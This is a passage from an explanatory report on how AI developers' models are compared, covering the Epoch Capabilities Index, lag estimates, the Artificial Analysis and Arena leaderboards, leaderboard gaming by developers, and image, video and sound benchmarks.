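METR tested two small parts of this skill in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments, where the models did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings suggest slow progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Unlike the engineering tests, the evaluation-design task is also scored by opinion, so METR's researchers could fail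 to recognize a good evaluation.

A claim that a developer is ahead in research should specify which part of research. There is fair evidence that models from Anthropic and OpenAI are the best at improving a program when the goal is clear and a computer can measure the result, but no good evidence that any developer's models lead in deciding which problems are worth working on. People still make most of those choices, so a company with slightly weaker models but better researchers could make faster progress.

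Predicting which ideas will work matters more when each experiment takes more time and compute. If an experiment takes an hour on one chip, a developer with models that are strong at engineering can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works, so it hardly needs to guess well in advance. If each experiment means training a large model for weeks, the developer can run only a few, so it's much more valuable to choose the right ones.

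## Combining many tests into one capability score

No single test covers mathematics, programming and office work together, and developers choose which results they publish. Moonshot AI published scores on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 looks slightly better than Sol by that count, but Moonshot picked the tests, and counting wins gives a narrow win on an easy test as much weight as a wide win on a hard one.

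Comparing models over time is also difficult because they outgrow the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, although o3 is the stronger model. The paper describes a way to place models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

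### How the index works

The ECI estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, *a*, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI puzzle test both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points, compared with only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

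Epoch uses only the scores to estimate the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all of them together. Suppose one model has scores on an old test and a newer one, while a second model has scores on the newer test and the newest. Their scores on the shared test show which model is stronger, and their other scores then show how much harder the newest test is than the oldest. The index contains many such overlapping chains.

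The test results don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

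Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing earns zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different effort settings, Epoch keeps the highest. This aims to capture the most a model can do, but it favours models that testers have tried in more ways. Harnesses also differ between the outside leaderboards, and sometimes between models on the same leaderboard.

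The index includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about its capability. This rule can exclude a very strong model, which might score above 90% on nearly every test it has taken.

The published score is the mean of the plausible values for *C*, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their scores. Every other model's interval gives a range for its score relative to the anchors.

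The index has changed since the paper of December 2025, in which Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Least squares finds the single set of values with the smallest total squared error, and it treats a five-point miss the same way on every benchmark. The paper's error bars showed only how far a model's value could move before the fit became 5% worse. The current version is Bayesian, so it estimates how probable each combination of values is, given the scores. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and noisier benchmarks count for less.

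Google DeepMind paid for the original research and employs two of its five authors. The fit uses no information about who made a model, and the code is public, so any bias towards Google's models would have to come from the choice of benchmarks.

### Why a saturated test cannot rank the leaders

Suppose two hypothetical models have ECI scores of 167 and 174. These are realistic values for the end of 2026, since Epoch AI's trend line, extended to early December, gives the next leading model a 90% chance of scoring between 165 and 175. The weaker model's ECI score is 21.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty. Multiplying by the slope of 0.08 gives 1.73, so the model's predicted score on WeirdML is 1/(1 + exp(−1.73)), or 85%. The same calculation gives the other results below. The third test is invented, with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 170.

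| Test | Model at 167 | Model at 174 | Difference | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.08) | 85% | 91% | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21) | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Invented test (difficulty 170, slope 0.21) | 35% | 70% | 35 points | 9.5 points |

The last column shows the noise for the weaker model, calculated with Epoch's formula. If results on a test have a standard deviation of *s* when the expected score is 50%, their standard deviation is 2*s*√(*μ*(1−*μ*)) when the expected score is *μ*. The assumed value of *s* is 10 percentage points for all three tests.

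The stronger model is about six months ahead at the recent pace of progress. On ARC-AGI, that lead is less than one percentage point, which is under half the noise, so the weaker model could easily score higher. WeirdML separates the two models a little better because its slope is shallow. On the invented test, the lead is nearly four times the noise.

A score of 98% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 164, 99% to 167 and 99.9% to 178. One or two questions, or a small error in the answer key, can therefore change a model's ECI by a year's progress. Adding more tests on which the top models score this high would barely help, so their positions depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them. The difficulty of those benchmarks is also the least certain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because so few models had done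 well on them.

### Where the developers stood in September 2026

Epoch AI's published data from 1 September 2026 give these scores for each developer's best model:

| Developer | Model | Released (2026) | ECI | 90% interval | First model to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | – |
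| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August version | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 |
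| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied, since the 0.8-point gap between them is small compared with intervals six points wide. Both were probably ahead of everyone else. The six developers from Moonshot AI to Meta were within 2.2 points of one another, too close to rank. Kimi K3 scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's 161.1, even though it had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published.

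Timing strongly affected Google's place in the table. In September, its best-scoring model was from the cheaper Flash line because its last Pro model dated from February. Google released the Gemini 4 models in the following months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also replaced their leading models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index, so the September figures are better evidence of the gaps between developers than of who leads today.

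A model's score can also change when the model itself has not, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, which shifts older scores slightly. GPT-5.2 Pro had between 152 and 153 points in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, but 155.1 in the September data. The difference equals about two months of progress, so scores from different dates should not be compared.

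### Turning points into months

Because ECI points mean little to most people, analysts often convert them into time. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Among models without this kind of reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

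One way to convert the gap into months is to divide it by this rate. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. Another way is to find the first leading model that scored as high as K3 and count the months between their releases. That model was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before K3. The two methods agree here, but neither is precise. The second would give 2.8 months if K3's true score were at the top of its interval, and 7.1 months if it were at the bottom.

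The second method's results also jump, because leading models appear only every month or two. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0.3 points more than Grok 4.6 and came out ten days earlier, but Qwen was 4.9 months behind at release and Grok was 6.2 months behind, largely because the score of GPT-5.3 Codex happens to fall between theirs.

Epoch has published several average lags:

| Who trails whom | Measure | Period or date | Average lag |
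|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind the best models | ECI | earlier estimate | 3 months (7 points) |
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Open-weight behind closed | furniture assembly test | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed | cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese behind American | ECI | from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

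The furniture test, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The differences between the rows suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier on the general mix of benchmarks than on some specific skills.

The average lag for Chinese models is longer than the one for open-weight models, partly because it goes back to 2023 and includes a 14-month gap. In the September data, the best Chinese model was the open-weight Kimi K3, and its lag at release was close to the four months Epoch found for open-weight models in general.

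However, the number of months that a given gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap that Epoch AI reported in May would take almost seven months to cover, not four. The frontier was probably moving faster than usual, since the top score rose by 5.5 points between early February and late April. At 6 points a year, the pace of models that did not reason at length before answering, the same gap would take 16 months to cover.

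The conversion also assumes that two models with equal scores are equally capable, which may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune these models more aggressively to benchmarks, and if so, the real gap is wider. The conversion uses public release dates, so a developer that keeps a strong model to itself for months looks less advanced than it is. The lag also doesn't predict how long a company will take to catch up. A company four months behind may need much longer than that to reach today's frontier if it lacks the chips or the ideas, and the frontier will have advanced by then.

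### Is capability one thing?

Giving each model only one number implies that a model with a higher score is better at everything, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they adopted the assumption because it was the simplest one to try. It worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in the results, on average. The capability scores also tracked METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85. The current index can no longer be checked this way because it includes the time horizons among its benchmarks.

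The prediction errors differed by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A single score combines these strengths, so how the developers compare depends on how many coding and image tests it includes. Adding ten more coding benchmarks would probably raise the scores of Anthropic's models without any change in what they can do.

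*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested the assumption on a different dataset, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main analysis used 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu applied factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only that factor. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers, did not form a separate factor.

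A second test gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work-related benchmarks, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be chance, and the three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. This advantage appeared only with linear methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better. One number therefore captures most of what these tests measure but probably misses something real.

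How much it matters what a single score leaves out depends on the comparison. Zhu found that the dominant factor followed release dates closely, so a single score mostly distinguishes newer models from older ones. That is useful for measuring progress over several years. But frontier developers all have recent models, so comparing them depends more on differences that release date doesn't explain. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the dominant factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure the drop was real.

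An alternative is to give each model several scores. Researchers outside Epoch have rebuilt the index with four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering. They wanted to put people on the same scale as models, which a single score doesn't allow. Most people find the ARC puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, and one number can't produce both orders of difficulty. The four-skill version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

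Estimating separate skill scores requires far more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts do at least as well as average people and that new releases usually improve on old ones, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. Even with those assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. Separate skill scores would be more useful for choosing between developers if testers ran the same wide range of tests on every leading model.

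As a compromise, Epoch AI also publishes scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. These scores can show the strengths of specialized models, which may rank low on the general index despite being excellent in their field. Other specialized models don't appear on the general index. AlphaFold, for example, can't answer questions about law or write software, so one of Google DeepMind's most important systems adds nothing to the company's position on the index.

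### Where the Artificial Analysis index disagrees

Artificial Analysis takes a more direct approach in its Intelligence Index. As Zhu describes it, one operator runs every model on a fixed set of tests with a single harness. Every model takes the same exam, so there is no need to estimate which exam was harder, and a developer can't gain by reporting only its good results. An ECI score, by contrast, may combine different tests for different models. (Anthropic also has an internal version of the ECI, built largely on private tests, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.)

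A fixed exam becomes less useful as models improve, so Artificial Analysis has to change its tests, and scores from before and after a change are not comparable. Fable 5 scored 60 in June on version 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 in November on version 4.2, but this does not mean they are equally capable. The ECI can include new tests without starting again, which makes it the better choice for following developers over several years.

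Both indices put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. Equal totals can hide large differences on individual tests. One of the tests discussed with version 4.2, GDP.pdf, requires models to draw on evidence scattered through long professional documents, and gives credit only for answers that meet all of the experts' criteria. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. To tie overall, Fable must have scored higher on other tests.

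The Intelligence Index and the ECI differ most clearly on Z.ai. Its open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 and GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The first model to match GLM-5.2 on the ECI was Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag there is almost seven months, twice as long.

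A third set of tests gives a result closer to the ECI's. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of Z.ai's general lag in June. The shorter figure may still be right for a customer whose work resembles the tests in the Intelligence Index.

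## Generated images, video and sound

Generated images, video and sound need their own tests, because the developers that lead in them are not always the ones that lead in general capability. Anthropic shares the lead on the general capability indices but has no model on the main leaderboards for images, video or speech. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, makes one of the highest-rated video models but rarely appears in comparisons of reasoning. Most of these tests rely on human votes, because a request for a picture of a rainy street has no single correct answer.

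### What the models make, and who competes

Leaderboards compare models on one kind of task at a time, such as making an image from a text prompt or changing a photograph as instructed. These were some of the strongest or best-known competitors in 2026:

| Task | Frontier and leading Chinese developers | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Images from text | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Meta, Alibaba | Microsoft, Reve, ByteDance, Black Forest Labs |
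| Image editing | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Alibaba | Luma AI |
| Video, usually with sound | Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Alibaba, Meta | Kuaishou, ByteDance, MiniMax, Black Forest Labs |
| Speech from text | Alibaba, Google DeepMind | Speechify, Cartesia, StepFun |
| Music | Google DeepMind | Suno, ElevenLabs |
| Interactive worlds | Google DeepMind | PixVerse, World Labs |

Some of the specialists are large businesses. In November, investors valued Kuaishou's video division, Kling AI, at about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own stock market value, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*.

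Speech is the closest contest. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in August, Speechify's Simba 3.2 had 1,229 points, Alibaba's best model had 1,227 and Google's had 1,212, with margins of error of 13 to 16 points. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) reported that two months earlier, another Alibaba model was first and 24 points separated the top five.

An interactive world is a video that responds to a player's controls, so the model has to produce each frame quickly and keep areas outside the player's view consistent. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran at 24 frames a second and kept a scene consistent for a few minutes. In January 2026 the start-up PixVerse released a world model, which *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王, 2026) calls the first to run in real time at 1080p. The two big voting sites, Arena and Artificial Analysis, don't rank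 interactive worlds, so most of the evidence comes from the developers' own demonstrations.

A missing entry shows only that the testers had no model of that kind they could use from a developer, which might still be able to build one. Anthropic has concentrated on text and code, and nobody outside the company can say how good a Claude image generator would be. OpenAI built a strong video model, Sora, but closed it in the first half of 2026 for commercial reasons, according to 王. Video generation uses a lot of compute, which a developer may prefer to use for other models.

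A leaderboard entry for an old model can mislead as much as a missing entry. In May, OpenAI's best video model, Sora 2 Pro, was fourth on Arena with 1,368 points. In December it had the same score but was 14th, because newer models ranked above it. The drop shows how far competitors have advanced since OpenAI stopped making video models, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI could make now.

### Turning votes into ratings

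On Arena, a site that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, a user enters a prompt, sees the results from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena reports more than 82 million votes, for text and code as well as media. It has to rank the models from these votes, even though many pairs have rarely been compared directly.

It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number for its strength, *s*. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). A rating *R* is the same number on a logarithmic scale, 400 × log₁₀(*s*) plus a constant, which turns the formula into:

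P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

If A leads B by 50 points, A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of votes, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

A computer finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. The ratings then predict the result for pairs that voters have never compared. For example, if model A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time. This assumes that voters' preferences form a consistent order. If A makes the best photographs and C the best lettering, the winner depends on the prompt, and the ratings depend on how many prompts of each kind voters chose.

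Small leads take many votes to establish. If model A beats model B by 57 votes to 43, its estimated lead is 49 Elo points, but the margin of error is about 69 points either way. With 10,000 votes split in the same proportion, the margin falls to about 7 points.

As with the ECI, only differences between ratings are meaningful. Arena (2026) lists the best open-weight video model, MiniMax H3, at "95% of the frontier score" because it has 1,456 points and the leader has 1,541. If Arena had set its scale 1,000 points lower, the models would have 456 and 541 points, and H3 would be at 84%. The gap would still be 85 points, and a gap of that size means that voters prefer the leader 62% of the time.

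Artificial Analysis uses the same formula but controls the voting more tightly. For video, its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a pool of private evaluators whom the company screens in advance. They can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds, and they wear headphones when sound is part of the test. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards all of an evaluator's votes from a session if they fail these checks. It also evens out the volume so that louder clips don't have an advantage.

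Arena's users choose their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis writes a set (1,000 for video with sound) and samples it evenly across ten uses, such as advertising and architecture, and across capabilities such as physics, camera movement and lip sync. Using its own prompts makes the test repeatable, but sampling them evenly gives architectural fly-throughs as much weight as social media clips, which may not match what customers want. Artificial Analysis also notes that its margins of error may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation assumes that votes are independent, although each evaluator casts many.

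### The leaders in late 2026

OpenAI leads for images on both sites. The table gives each company's highest-rated model on Arena in mid-November and on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in late September. The two scales have different starting points, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Company | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,428 ± 5 | 1,195 ± 9 |
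| Microsoft | 1,387 ± 12 | 1,148 ± 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,328 ± 9 | 1,124 ± 8 |
| SpaceXAI | 1,318 ± 7 | 1,153 ± 11 |
| Reve | 1,302 ± 8 | 912 ± 9 |
| Meta | 1,266 ± 4 | 1,112 ± 10 |
| Alibaba | 1,254 ± 7 | 1,088 ± 10 |
| ByteDance | 1,249 ± 4 | 1,079 ± 8 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1,161 ± 4 | 1,027 ± 9 |
| Z.ai | 1,012 ± 9 | 889 ± 7 |

OpenAI has a clear but not large lead. It is 41 points ahead of the next company on Arena and 42 on Artificial Analysis, so it would win about 56% of votes against the runner-up on either site. Reve, a small image company, scores well on Arena but very poorly on Artificial Analysis, because Artificial Analysis had rated only its model from March 2025.

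The lead was much larger in June, when OpenAI's best model on Arena was 104 points ahead of the next company's, enough to win 65% of votes against it. The comparison is rough because, since 26 October, the ranking has also counted image votes from agent sessions, where people may ask for different things (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

Ranks change even faster than gaps. In August, Microsoft announced a model in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*. By 29 November, the model was seventh in Arena's art category, behind five OpenAI models and its own successor. In image editing, an OpenAI model led Arena by 75 points in May, while the next five models, from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, were within five points of one another.

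The two sites give different results for video. The first column below shows Arena's text-to-video ratings on 1 December. The second comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* in late October, where the model had to animate a given picture and add sound.

| Company | Arena, video from text | Artificial Analysis, video from an image |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,541 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, 1,132 ± 17 |
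| Kuaishou | Kling 4.0, 1,505 | Kling 3.0 Omni, 1,004 ± 17 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok Imagine Video 1.5, 1,487 | the same model, 1,067 ± 17 |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.5, 1,487 | the same model, 1,138 ± 17 |
| Alibaba | Wan 3.0, 1,476 | the same model, 1,127 ± 16 |
| MiniMax | H3, 1,456 | the same model, 1,140 ± 16 |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Video, 1,456 | FLUX 3 Max, 1,138 ± 15 |

In May, Arena's margins of error for the leading video models were 7 to 14 points. If December's are similar, Google's 36-point lead over Kuaishou is probably real. Older versions of Google's Omni held second and third place, but they led Kling 4.0 by only 6 to 9 points, which is close to a tie.

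On Artificial Analysis, MiniMax, Black Forest Labs, ByteDance, Google and Alibaba were all level. The two leaderboards differ most on MiniMax H3, which was 58 points behind Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash on Arena but 8 points ahead on Artificial Analysis. The starting picture may explain part of this, because a model that is given the first frame doesn't have to compose the scene. The leaderboards also use different voters and prompts. There is fair evidence that Google's newest model is the best at making video from text, but much less that Google leads in video generally.

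H3 also matters because anyone can download it. In late November it scored 1,159 points, with a margin of 13, for generating video from text on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Kling 3.0 Pro, a closed model from February, is set at 1,000 on that scale, so evaluators would prefer H3 to it 71% of the time.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

People vote for the outputs they like, and a developer can find out what those are before it releases a model. An unnamed image model appeared on Arena on 12 August 2025 and became the most-voted model in the site's history. Google released it under its own name two weeks later, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). Such tests also let users try new models early, but a developer can run many of them in private and release only the model that does best.

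*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Arena's text ranking, then called Chatbot Arena. It covered 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired.

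A developer can raise its score just by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the highest rating. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, the two ratings differed by 17 points. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average.

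Training on data from the site may help more. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena's operators replied that every developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more. They said the public ranking showed the version the developer had released, with new votes collected after release. They also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so a gain there is not a gain on Arena.

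The reply deals well with luck, since new votes on the released model will gradually remove a lucky 10 points. But they won't remove an advantage gained by choosing the version voters like best, because voters will continue to prefer it. The ranking is therefore a fair measure of popularity with Arena's users, but a flawed measure of capability, because a developer that tested 27 versions on those users has an advantage over one that tested a single version, even if their models are equally capable.

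The version of Llama 4 that came second on Arena was not the one Meta released. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said the released model "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

Arena's text rankings, which are based on votes, still differ from capability scores. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,526 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), although Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models beat it on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top eight, while its successor, Opus 4.8, was 27th. Arena also has a commercial interest in developers' goodwill because it sells them evaluations. Its annualised revenue has reached $100 million.

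### Comparing whole collections of images

Votes are slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for a formula that could replace them. For years the standard one was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017. It compares a large collection of generated images with a large collection of real ones. An older image-recognition network, Inception, turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. For each collection, the method then calculates the average of these lists, *μ*, and a table Σ of how the features vary together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated, the distance is:

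FID = ‖*μ*_r − *μ*_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr means the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the two collections have the same averages and the same variation.

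The FID formula does not include the prompt, so a model that answered every request for a dog with a realistic car could score well if its whole collection contained the right mix of dogs and cars. A model that had memorised the real images would score almost perfectly. FID also reduces each collection's image features to averages and variation, which misses more complicated patterns, and its value changes with the number of images. The Inception network that supplies these features was trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, so its features are poorly suited to modern illustrations or posters full of text.

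*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana and colleagues, 2024) found that FID can contradict human raters and miss gradual improvements in an image. The paper proposed a replacement that uses features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Researchers still report FID for small experimental models, but it is not useful for ranking OpenAI's image generator against Google's.

### Following the prompt

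GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image contains what the user asked for. Its 553 prompts are short, such as a request for two clocks or for a red apple to the left of a green cup. An object detector checks whether the right objects are present, counts them and compares their positions, and CLIP classifies their colours. The score is the share of images with everything correct. At launch, the automated scoring agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, compared with 88% agreement between annotators.

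*GenEval 2* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025) found that for newer models, GenEval's scores had drifted from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points. GenEval's checker was trained on ordinary photographs and made mistakes on the images that newer models produce. A human study showed that the test had been saturated for some time.

GenEval 2's prompts contain more objects, properties and relationships than its predecessor's. Its scoring method breaks each prompt into small questions, such as whether there are three dogs and whether they are green. A model that can read images answers each question, and the method combines the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. The resulting scores agreed with human judgements better than a single overall rating did. At launch, the new test was much harder than the old one for the leading models of 2025, but OpenAI and Google have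 since replaced theirs.

### Video quality and physics

VBench, published in late 2023, splits video quality into 16 aspects and measures each with its own program. For example, one checks whether the main subject looks the same from frame to frame, and others measure flicker, smoothness of motion and how closely the video matches the prompt. VBench's results agreed closely with human preferences, but the comparison covered only four models, which differed a lot in quality.

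By 2025 the leading models' total scores had clustered in the low to middle 80s out of 100. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses harder tests in 18 categories. It checks whether human bodies keep the right shape, whether a plot unfolds in the order requested and whether objects behave sensibly, mainly by having models that can interpret video answer questions about each clip. Scores at launch left much room for improvement. They again agreed closely with human judgments, but that comparison again covered only four models.

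Neither version covers sound, which most leading video models now generate. *VABench* (2025) scores 15 aspects of video with sound, including whether lips match speech and whether noises come at the right moment. Some aspects separate models better than others. In the paper's supplementary results, artistry scores for video made from text range only from 3.61 to 3.84. Kling with separately added sound scores 3.84, and Google's Veo 3 scores 3.83. Veo 3 has a clearer lead in clarity of speech, where it scores 2.55 and the next model scores 2.40. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

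A smooth and attractive video can still show a ball falling through a table. Physics-IQ (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests for such errors by comparing generated video with footage of real experiments. Its 396 eight-second clips show 66 events, such as a domino chain or a liquid pouring, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds, or a single frame if it can't take video, and must generate the next five. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real clips, and measures how much their pixels differ.

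Real events never repeat exactly, so Physics-IQ uses the difference between two real takes of the same event as its standard. A generated clip scores 100% if it is as close to reality as a second take. The best model scored 29.5%, and OpenAI's original Sora scored 10%. Yet Sora's clips were the hardest to tell from real film, and across all the models, visual realism was unrelated to physical accuracy.

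The method has a weakness, because a video can be physically plausible without matching the one outcome on film. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having people judge whether generated videos of 200 kinds of action, from hammering to gymnastics, follow the prompt and obey everyday physics. On the hardest actions, the best model's videos did both only 22% of the time.

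Both tests were far from saturated in early 2025, but the models they tested are now several generations old. In January 2026, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* found that AI video tools still struggled with complex human movement. The physics category on Artificial Analysis is more useful for comparing current models. It ranks them by votes on clips generated from prompts about collisions, heat or breaking objects, although voters can only judge which clip looks right.

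### Where votes and automatic tests disagree

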